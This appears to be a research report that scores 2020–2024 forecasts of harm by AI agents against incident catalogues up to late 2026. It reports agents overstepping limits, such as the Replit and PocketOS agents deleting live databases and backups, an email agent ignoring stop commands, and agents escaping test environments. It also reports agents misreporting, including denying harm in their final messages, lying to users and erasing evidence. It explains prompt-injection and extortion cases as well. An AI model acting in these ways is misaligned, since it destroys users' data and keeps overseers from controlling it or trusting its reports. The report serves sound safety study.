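# How well forecasts from 2020 to 2024 anticipated the first harms caused by AI agents

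## How a forecast of agent harm can be scored

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, decides which tools to use, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service, and acts on the results. It can send messages, run commands or move money itself, whereas a chatbot leaves those actions to the user. Between 2020 and 2024, forecasters, researchers, companies and governments publicly predicted what harm agents would do. By December 2026, the record of what agents had done was long enough to check many of those predictions.

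The idea of an AI agent reached a wide public in the spring of 2023 with Auto-GPT, an open-source program by Toran Bruce Richards. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop in which the model wrote a list of subtasks, carried one out with a tool such as web search, read the result and chose the next. It often repeated steps without finishing anything. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could read a screen and work the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which did much the same inside a web browser. Coding agents, which write software, run it, read the error messages and try again, spread over the same period and were ordinary working tools by 2026. They often run on a developer's own machine with the developer's own passwords. Forecasters writing in late 2024 could therefore examine several agent products, none of which existed in 2020.

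The forecasts scored below date from 2020 to 2024, and the outcomes run to early December 2026. Self-driving cars are excluded because an Uber test car had already killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. If they were included, a 2021 forecast that "an autonomous system will kill somebody" would have predicted something that had already happened.

### What counts as an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. It also quotes the OECD's distinction between an AI incident, where harm has occurred, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. This report uses "agent incident" slightly more broadly, for cases in which an agent's action caused harm or somebody showed that it could.

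*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes realised harm from demonstrated harm, using two cases from the summer of 2025. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. Somebody lost data, so the harm was realised. In June, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The attack worked on a real product, but there was no documented harm to a customer, so the harm was only demonstrated. Someone who forecast in 2023 that office assistants would leak company secrets can count the Copilot case as a success only if demonstrated harms qualify.

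Harm from an agent can come from three sources. In misuse, a person deliberately directs the agent to do harm, for instance by having it write and send fraudulent emails to chosen victims. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that somebody has hidden in text it reads, such as a web page or an email, as in the Copilot attack. The third source is the agent's own error, when it does damage while carrying out its assigned task and nobody is trying to make it do so. Examples include the Replit incident and a 2024 case that Ezell and colleagues cite, in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

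Incidents rarely have a single cause. If an agent reads a malicious web page and emails private data to a stranger, the attacker wrote the page, but the developer also failed to filter the agent's input. For scoring, the category depends on who wanted the harm. It is misuse if the person instructing the agent wanted it, prompt injection if an outsider wanted it and placed text where the agent would read it, and agent error if nobody wanted it.

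Chatbots are a borderline case. When a person follows bad medical advice from a chatbot, the person acts, so Kumar and colleagues count such cases under a separate heading. They attribute an action to an agent only when the system takes the consequential step with no human choice in between. A chatbot that fetches a web address on its own and leaks data in doing so meets this rule. Even with the rule, they flagged the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Harms from chatbot advice do not count as agent incidents below, though some forecasters plainly had them in mind.

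It is harder to decide whether to count evaluation agents, which a developer runs, or has others run, in a test before or apart from any release to customers. Testers often switch off safeguards and encourage the agent to misbehave, so its behavior inside the test is more like a crash-test result than an accident. But a test can also hurt people outside it, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and a forecaster who wrote that "AI agents will break into a company's systems" probably gave no thought to whether the agent would be on sale. Since neither including nor excluding evaluation agents is obviously correct, this report gives results both ways.

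### Probabilities and dates

A forecast stated as a probability is the easiest to score. If *p* is the probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all the forecasts in a set. Lower is better. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 40% to an agent destroying a company's data by the end of 2025, 20% to an agent stealing more than a million dollars, and 5% to an agent shutting down a hospital. Only the first happens. The scores are (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, 0.04, and 0.0025, and the average is about 0.13. Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25.

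The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were shading their forecasts to suit whatever system their employers used to grade them, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. The algebra is short. If a forecaster really believes the chance is *b* but states *p*, the expected score is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

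The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *b*. If the forecaster believes the probability is 30%, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 0% gives 0.30, where lower is better. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

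How good a Brier score is depends on how often the events happen. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (Brier's original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. Today's version halves these figures.) When events are rare, a low score can show even less skill. If one of twenty questions about agent harm comes true, a person who answers 5% to all of them scores less than 0.05 on today's version without showing any insight into which harm was coming. A weather bureau can look up how often it rains in January, but nobody in 2022 had a record of agent incidents to look up. Such questions therefore have no natural baseline, and a Brier score on them is most informative when two forecasters answered the same ones.

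The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.980 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.998, even though the second forecaster considered it ten times less likely.

Some forecasts give a date rather than a yes or no, and these can be scored by where the event fell in the forecaster's stated range. Suppose a forecaster gave the first theft of money by an agent a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2024, 50% by the end of 2026 and 90% by the end of 2032. A theft at the end of July 2025 would fall at about the 22% point, by linear interpolation between the first two dates. That is earlier than the forecaster's middle guess but well inside the range. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Over many forecasts, about a tenth of events should arrive before the 10% date, and if half of them do, the forecaster's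 dates were systematically too late. If the theft had still not happened by early December 2026, the forecast could be scored as a yes-or-no one. The forecaster gave it about a 49% chance of happening by then, so the score would be 0.24. A very wide range shows little skill even when the event falls inside it, since a range from next year to 2100 will include almost any date. If a forecaster gives only a middle date, we can judge only whether the event came before or after it.

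### Forecasts in words

Many statements about agents included neither a probability nor a range. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer thinks it is inappropriate to force a Brier score on such texts. This seems right, because the grader would have to invent the probability. People who scored older futurists faced the same problem and disagreed about it.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a project he had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He wanted to know whether people who think about the distant future get it right at all. Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions. Its graders gave 2 points to a clear hit, 1 to a prediction that was nearly right or too ambiguous to settle, and 0 to a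 clear miss. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Gavin Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the record neither great nor terrible, and Karnofsky concluded that it seemed fine.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed in an essay published the same year. Luu graded a set of well-known futurists on their predictions as written. Among those whose predictions were concrete enough to score, the highest score was 10%. Luu objected that Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, because Luu would count near misses as misses. The table shows how much this choice affects the scores for predictions thirty or more years ahead.

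| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous cases left out | Share right, ambiguous cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The last column is too harsh, because Arb put truly ambiguous cases and near misses in one class, and Luu would drop the ambiguous ones. Still, the columns differ less than Karnofsky's optimistic assessment and Luu's pessimistic one, and more of that disagreement comes from what each counted as a prediction. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a claim that something "may well" happen, which is true whether or not it happens. Strictness affects even a good predictor's score. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, and Luu gives them 4.5 out of 9 as written, but between 7 and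 8 if being right about the direction is enough.

Luu's argument about wording is the stronger one, but a purely strict reading loses information. Luu found John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, too vague to score, but thought his general picture of the future was better than those of almost all the other futurists. A strict reading also loses information about difficulty. The overall percentages don't show that, on the predictions Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov was right 10 times and wrong 11, while Heinlein was right once and wrong 16 times.

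Each verbal forecast of agent harm gets three marks: one for kind (what harm), one for source (who or what caused it) and one for timing. Each mark is right, partly right, wrong or not stated, and "partly right" never counts as right. A forecast is partly right on kind if a neighbouring harm occurred, such as deleted records where the forecaster expected stolen ones, or if researchers only demonstrated a harm that the forecaster said would happen. It is partly right on source if the forecaster rightly expected an attacker but got the method wrong, and partly right on timing if it missed by less than a year. A claim about what will come first must match the first case, while a claim that something will happen at all needs only one matching event.

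Suppose a newspaper columnist writes in May 2023: "By the end of 2025 criminals will plant instructions in an email and get an AI assistant to hand over a firm's customer list. That will be the first real damage these things do." Suppose also that the first realised harm comes in February 2026, when a bookkeeping agent that nobody has tampered with attaches a firm's customer list to a batch of invoices and sends it to three hundred strangers.

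- **Kind: right.** The agent disclosed a customer list.
- **Source: wrong.** The columnist named prompt injection, and the cause was the agent's own error.
- **Timing: partly right.** The event came two months late.

If researchers had shown the email trick on a real product in 2024, the source mark would not change, because the columnist predicted real damage. Without the phrase "by the end of 2025", timing would be marked "not stated", which is neither a success nor a failure. If the columnist had written that criminals "could" do this, no outcome would have refuted it. Such warnings can still name the right harm and source, and a reader may have been wise to heed them, but they should be counted separately from forecasts that could have been proved wrong.

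These marks are still judgements. Spicer, of the forecasting group Sage, had a language model extract the predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and grade them with Arb's three-level rubric. The model and Arb had ten predictions in common and gave seven of them the same mark. The sample is tiny, but disagreement on three in ten is a reason not to rely on small differences between forecasters' marks.

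### Hindsight, selection and late probabilities

Anyone who grades a 2022 forecast in 2026 knows what happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who were told how a historical episode ended judged that ending to have been more likely than people who were not told. They were largely unaware of the effect, and overestimated what they and others would have known without being told. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, measured the effect with 90 participants at Heidelberg. Those who did not know the outcome of a short scenario gave it an average probability of 50%. Those who had read the outcome gave it 59%, although the instructions had explained hindsight bias and told them to answer as if they did not know.

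It is unclear how robust the effect is. Under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the replication project FORRT lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study; one succeeded and two failed. When Salmen and colleagues removed the outcome from the page and asked the same people again, the average fell back to 49%. The practical lesson for a grader is to read the forecast first, write down what would make it right or wrong, and only then open the record of incidents.

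Hindsight can also make a grader too harsh. Leech recalls repeatedly smirking at claims from the 1950s, then realising that they had come true under other names. A forecast from 2020 will not say "agent" or "prompt injection", so a grader who searches for those words will miss it.

Choosing which forecasts to score after seeing which came true distorts the result more than either error. Luu describes how a futurist with a 4% success rate can become famous by making 500 predictions and talking about the 20 that came true. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list behind that figure and found 7%. Forecasts about agents can be selected this way without any dishonesty, because after an incident journalists look for the person who predicted it and overlook the many who expected something else. To avoid this bias, Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia,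 and Karnofsky chose writers famous for their stories rather than for being right. Studies of agent forecasts can do the same by choosing whole sets, such as every relevant question on a platform or every item in a survey, before looking at which ones came true.

Probabilities on forecasting websites change until the question closes, so a forecast's score depends on which probability is used. Suppose a question about agent theft opens in January 2024 at 8%, the theft happens in July 2025, and the probability jumps to 97% on the news. The final probability scores 0.0009 and the opening one 0.85, where lower is better. Scores can also improve when nothing happens. If a question opens at 20% and drifts down to 1% in its final week simply because time is running out, its score improves from 0.04 to 0.0001. Each probability therefore needs a date, and only the opening probability and others from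 well before the event test foresight.

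## What the incident catalogues show

In 2026 several research groups published catalogues of agent incidents. Two of these catalogues are the most useful for scoring forecasts because they classify incidents by cause and separate real harm from demonstrations. Nobody was attacking the agent in 86% of the cases of real harm in one catalogue and 42% in the other.

### Harm with and without an attacker

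The higher figure comes from ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents search the web for incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026, as described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They included incidents in which an agent took an action through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, but excluded failures of research prototypes. The search produced 253 reports.

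Another agent then compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's account of the failure, a security advisory or the victim's own description. It confirmed 168 reports as written and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted two reports, and seven remained unconfirmed. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for further study. The team dropped incidents that were the fault of the vendor's infrastructure, that were not caused by the agent's own choice, or that nobody could reproduce without training a model. It also dropped cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, so the 199 contain no misuse.

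Only 72 of the 199 catalogued cases caused harm in the wild. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 come from vendors' evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns from threat reports. Among the 72 cases that caused harm, 62 involved no attacker, 2 involved prompt injection, and 8 involved an attacker who used a different method.

The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 cases. Data disclosure and containment breaches each accounted for 10. In a containment breach, an agent gets out of the environment meant to confine it.

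| Cause | What the agent did | Cases out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a high-impact step that a human process would have required someone to approve | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task to reach its goal, for example by escaping a test environment | 10 |
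| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 |
| All other causes | | 11 |

Most of these failures are mundane. In one case, an email assistant condensed its record of a long session to save space. The condensed version omitted the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

Language models assigned the labels, which is a reason for caution. Two models from different vendors labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the labels for attacker and cause in all of them. When a model labelled the 72 cases again without seeing the earlier answers, its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the originals in 66 cases. Even if the other six had all been wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still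 have none.

The 42% figure comes from the Agent Incident Registry, where people rather than models assigned the labels. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm.

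The registry's 487 records also include 92 safety failures, meaning events that no attacker triggered, and 87 of them caused realised harm. But some of the 487 records cover physical machines that do not use generative AI. Only 38 of the safety failures are among the 336, and 34 of those caused realised harm. These 34 are among the 81 realised harms from AI agents. Another 44 were attacks in the wild, and the remaining 3 began as researchers' disclosures or demonstrations but ended up affecting other people. In one of these, a demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

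Kumar and colleagues include misuse, which explains part of the gap between 86% and 42%, but not all of it. Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded 45 verified incidents in total, for any reason. Even if all 45 had been misuse with real victims, 62 of 117 realised harms would have had no attacker, or 53%, which is still above 42%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the two teams' sources, the periods they covered and how they labelled incidents. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on what they collected and how they coded it. There is no strong reason to prefer either catalogue, so the share of realised harms with no attacker is best given as a range, from 42% to 86%.

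The period used to score forecasts matters because the mix of incidents changed quickly. ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents, including demonstrations, numbered 63 for 2025 and 136 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker grew from 50 to 59, while incidents without one grew from 13 to 77. As a result, about four out of five incidents in 2025 had an attacker, compared with fewer than half in the first ten months of 2026.

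Some of this growth comes from evaluation agents. About 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker come from vendors' evaluations. At least 4 of the 72 realised harms also happened in these evaluations, because 10 of the 72 were goal overreach and only 6 goal-overreach incidents in the whole pool happened elsewhere. Judging by the causes listed for vendor evaluations, at most 19 of the 72 happened there. Removing all 19 would leave 43 of 53 realised harms (81%) without an attacker, so including evaluation agents makes little difference to this share.

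### Rebuilding the incidents

A news report usually describes what an agent destroyed and only guesses at why. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the guesses. They treated each report as a claim that an agent with a certain task, in an environment with a certain hazard, takes an action that causes the harm. They then built two offline copies of the environment, one with the hazard and a matched control without it, and ran the same model in both. The effect of the hazard on that model is

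Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed),

and the report is right about the cause, for that model, if the difference is greater than zero.

In an experimental version of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application. The project's tests use the same database as the live site, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, but everything else is the same. Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

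The team built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents, and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. After each session, ordinary code rather than a model checked files, sent mail and account balances for harm. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

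The results behind these averages varied a lot between replications. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant in 32 of the 108 replications, and in 51 none of the five models caused any harm. The paper's headline figure is that 89% of replications reproduced the harm, but this includes runs with older and weaker models and replications that the team changed after a first failure. The five current models alone reproduced the harm in 57 replications, or 53%.

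Prompt injection may be so rare among the realised harms because current models have become fairly good at ignoring malicious text, although it's also possible that few criminals have tried it. In the replications, all five models did less harm when they read injected instructions (0% to 28% of sessions) than when there was no attacker (20% to 31%). But they caused harm more often, in 49% to 73% of sessions, when the user had the agent install a malicious tool.

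The agents mostly seem to have missed the danger rather than accepted it. The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. The agent never mentioned the hazard before acting, although in 64 of the sessions it had already read an output that showed it. The team then retested replicated incidents in which the models had often repeated the harm, adding a note to each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. The warning helped the other models less, and two of them often saw the hazard and went ahead anyway.

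These percentages are not failure rates for products in use, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had already failed, and they filled in details that the reports left out. They also ran two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, through ten of the replications that involve destructive actions. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same replication. The experiments do support the explanation in many of the reports that an ordinary hazard is enough to cause the damage, without an attacker.

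### Broader and narrower lists

Other researchers have counted agent failures with different definitions, so adding their totals to the figures above would be a mistake.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They started with 3,754 records, picked out 950 candidates by product name, tag and title, and removed 255 that lacked an agent, an actual failure or a person who dealt with the agent. They count a broad range of systems as agents. In 453 of the 695 cases the person took part at every step, and many of these are chatbot conversations. The other 242 are closer to agents in the sense used here, but they still include a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

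The study does not separate incidents by attacker, so it offers little evidence about their source, but it offers more about how much time people had to react. One of its 12 overlapping types of failure, a visible failure that nobody had a chance to stop, occurred in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy cases (22%) and in 6 of the 453 others (1%). At PocketOS, for instance, a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The most common type at high autonomy, with 91 cases, was an agent that went beyond what its user had asked for. Forecasts that relied on a person noticing and stepping in look weak given these numbers.

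The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI systems, has a much narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for overreach and deception. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives breaking out of a test environment as an example of overreach, and lying to users or erasing evidence as examples of deception. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs.

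Very few of these cases involved actual harm. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The list is good evidence that agents sometimes knowingly break rules, which some forecasters predicted, but it cannot show how often they do so or how much damage results.

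The figure of 698 incidents, which circulated in the spring of 2026, comes from posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected almost 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or surprise, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model flagged 183,420 of them as possibly relevant. A stronger model then scored these out of 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

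The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend. But the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that also includes open disobedience. Of these, 516 scored 5, meaning that the evidence was partial, the conduct was minor or credibility was in doubt. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi complained that the study's wording is stronger than its data justify. This is fair about the word "scheming", though the researchers do publish the distribution of scores.

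Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, while the number of flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore does not explain the increase. Greater use of agents might, but the study doesn't measure how much agents were used.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody has a count of how many agents are in use or how many tasks they complete without trouble, so an increase in incidents in any catalogue could mean that agents became more dangerous or that there were more of them. Comparisons within a catalogue can also mislead. In the registry, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involve realised harm, against 8% of those on assistants. As Kumar and colleagues point out, this contrast mostly reflects how the events became public. Researchers' disclosures or demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records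 on assistants, but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems.

The balance between demonstrated and realised harm in the registry also depends heavily on how much a few publishers report. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 main records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. The ten largest sources together supplied 170. Without those ten, the share of records with realised harm rises from 24% to 40%.

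Companies have good reasons to keep failures quiet, and sometimes they do not know about them. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch. After OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for monitoring. In the ROGUE-AI replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

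Even published incidents are easy to miss. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one repository with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. They also checked a sample of the records their search had passed over and found that 8% belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed roughly 230 incidents.

Research teams also label the same incident differently. After a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this incident the highest scheming score in their data, 8 out of 9, while Wang, Xiao and colleagues classified it as an agent exceeding its task. Whether the incident counts towards a forecast of scheming therefore depends on which study is used.

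Finally, some reports are false. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. International outlets repeated the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. On October 14 Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed. Five days later, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had since investigated and found that a person, not an AI agent, had deleted the series by mistake and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but TV4 had to postpone the launch to 2027.

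A careless cataloguer would have recorded this report as data loss without an attacker, which is already the most common pattern. The ROGUE-AI team identified it as one of two reports, out of 253, that their sources contradicted. That count includes only cases in which someone published a correction, so the true number may be higher. Other reports are still disputed. For example, Wang, Xiao and colleagues attribute a 13-hour outage of a cloud service in mainland China to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, whereas Amazon blames misconfigured access controls.

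### Shares by source and kind

The table gives the shares of realised harm by source.

| Source of realised harm | Wang, Alam and colleagues, January 2025 to October 2026 | Kumar and colleagues, 2022 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62 of 72 (86%) | 34 of 81 (42%) |
| Any attacker | 10 of 72 (14%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Prompt injection alone | 2 of 72 (3%) | no separate figure |
| Began as research or disclosure | none | 3 of 81 (4%) |

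By kind, the 72 realised harms in ROGUE-AI divide into data loss (44%), data disclosure (14%), containment breaches (14%) and everything else (28%).

Both catalogues confirm the forecast that agents would do real damage by their own mistakes. ROGUE-AI's count also confirms the forecast that such mistakes would cause most of the damage, but the registry's count contradicts it. ROGUE-AI does not support the forecast that prompt injection would be the main source of real damage. Neither catalogue gives a usable share for misuse, so forecasts about criminals who direct agents have to be checked against individual cases. Forecasts that name a sum of money have to be checked the same way, because Kumar and colleagues found the information on financial losses too patchy to analyse.

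## The first serious cases, with their dates

Many agent incidents have two dates: the day the harm happened and the day the public learned of it. These dates coincide for Replit's deleted database but are four months apart for the companies that Google's Gemini broke into during a test. We score a forecast's timing against the day the harm happened, unless the forecaster was predicting a public report.

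### Candidates before 2025

A well-known early case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for mourners. It told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt lost money without anyone attacking the chatbot, but this was not an agent incident, because the chatbot only gave advice and he bought the tickets himself. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

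In April 2023 an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter. The user's instructions were misuse, but the program harmed nobody and revealed no new way to cause harm.

Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, is harder to classify. In November 2024 its makers invited the public to pay to try to talk it into giving its money away, which it had been instructed not to do. One player succeeded and won about $47,000. The money was a prize, so nobody lost anything they had not agreed to risk. At most, the game showed that a stranger could persuade an agent to hand over its funds.

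The strongest candidate before 2025 is the broken computer that Ezell and colleagues cite. In the autumn of 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent he had written to find his desktop computer on the network and log in to it. The agent did so, then began upgrading the system's software without being asked, and afterwards the computer would not start. The harm actually happened and involved no attacker, so anyone who predicted in 2021 that an agent would break a computer by the end of 2024 was right. But the only source is Shlegeris, the agent was his own script rather than a product, and he did not report losing any data.

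### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. A code freeze was in effect, but the agent still had the credentials for the live database, and Wang, Alam and colleagues note that its task seemed to need a database change. The agent ran commands that deleted the live data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to July 18, the day Lemkin posted about it.

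Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion within days. SFist (2025) reported that he called it unacceptable, said it should never have been possible and offered Lemkin a refund. The company also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which removes the most likely cause of the accident.

It is less clear how much Lemkin lost. The agent wrote that restoring the database would not work, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered the data by hand. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The case still counts as data loss because the live records were gone until he restored them, but it does not support a forecast of permanent loss. Lemkin's screenshots show the agent writing that it had "panicked". That is poor evidence of the cause, since the model wrote the explanation afterwards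 and was also wrong about the recovery.

Smaller losses may have occurred earlier without attracting attention. The Replit case is the first of these that the agent's maker confirmed, so its date is the safest to score forecasts against.

The email assistant described earlier, which lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, belonged to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The account comes from Yue, and the catalogues differ on the damage. Wang, Alam and colleagues count more than 200 deleted emails, while the heading in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* records only that the agent "tried to delete" her emails despite commands to stop. The ignored commands are more worrying than the number of emails, because many plans for safe agents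 depend on the user being able to interrupt them.

PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses, suffered a much more serious loss in April 2026. The company was using Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the whole production database and every backup. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers lost reservations and customer records. The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated, so the details are less certain than those of the Replit case, where the vendor's chief executive described what had happened.

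Agents were still deleting live databases a year after the Replit incident. On July 13, 2026, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied a table of users in his production database. He had asked it to create sample data for local testing. His project's test settings pointed to the live database, so when the agent ran the tests and cleaned up after them, it deleted real records. Three days earlier, the investor Matt Shumer had reported that an agent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

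Other reports have less evidence. In September 2026 a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said the agent had deleted about 48,000 live project files in 103 seconds while repairing what were supposed to be isolated copies. Nobody has independently verified this, but the date of the first data loss does not depend on it.

### Lost money

The clearest case of an agent losing money through its own mistake came in February 2026. A stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and X account, for a small donation. It sent him tokens worth about $441,000. Wang, Alam and colleagues attribute the error to a token amount in the wrong unit. No hacker was involved, and the agent could make the transfer without anyone's approval.

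The sum is the tokens' market value. Anyone who sold that many at once would probably have received far less, so a forecast that an agent would lose "more than $400,000" would be correct at market value but open to dispute.

When the ROGUE-AI team rebuilt the situation offline, five current models did not repeat the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, did. The team concludes that current models no longer make this error. That may be true, but the team ran so few sessions that it could have missed a 10% failure rate.

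Almost a year earlier, in March 2025, an attacker got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posted about cryptocurrency markets, and queued messages telling it to send money. The agent transferred about $106,000 in ether, and its maintainer confirmed the theft. This resembles a burglary more than prompt injection, because the attacker took over the operator's own controls. Still, the agent made the transfer, so the forecast that criminals would steal money through an agent first came true in March 2025, while the forecast that an agent would lose money by accident did not come true until February 2026.

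### Intrusions that people directed

Anthropic is the main source on the first intrusions in which people misused AI agents. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. A person directed the agent throughout as it searched for weak points, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take and how much to ask for.

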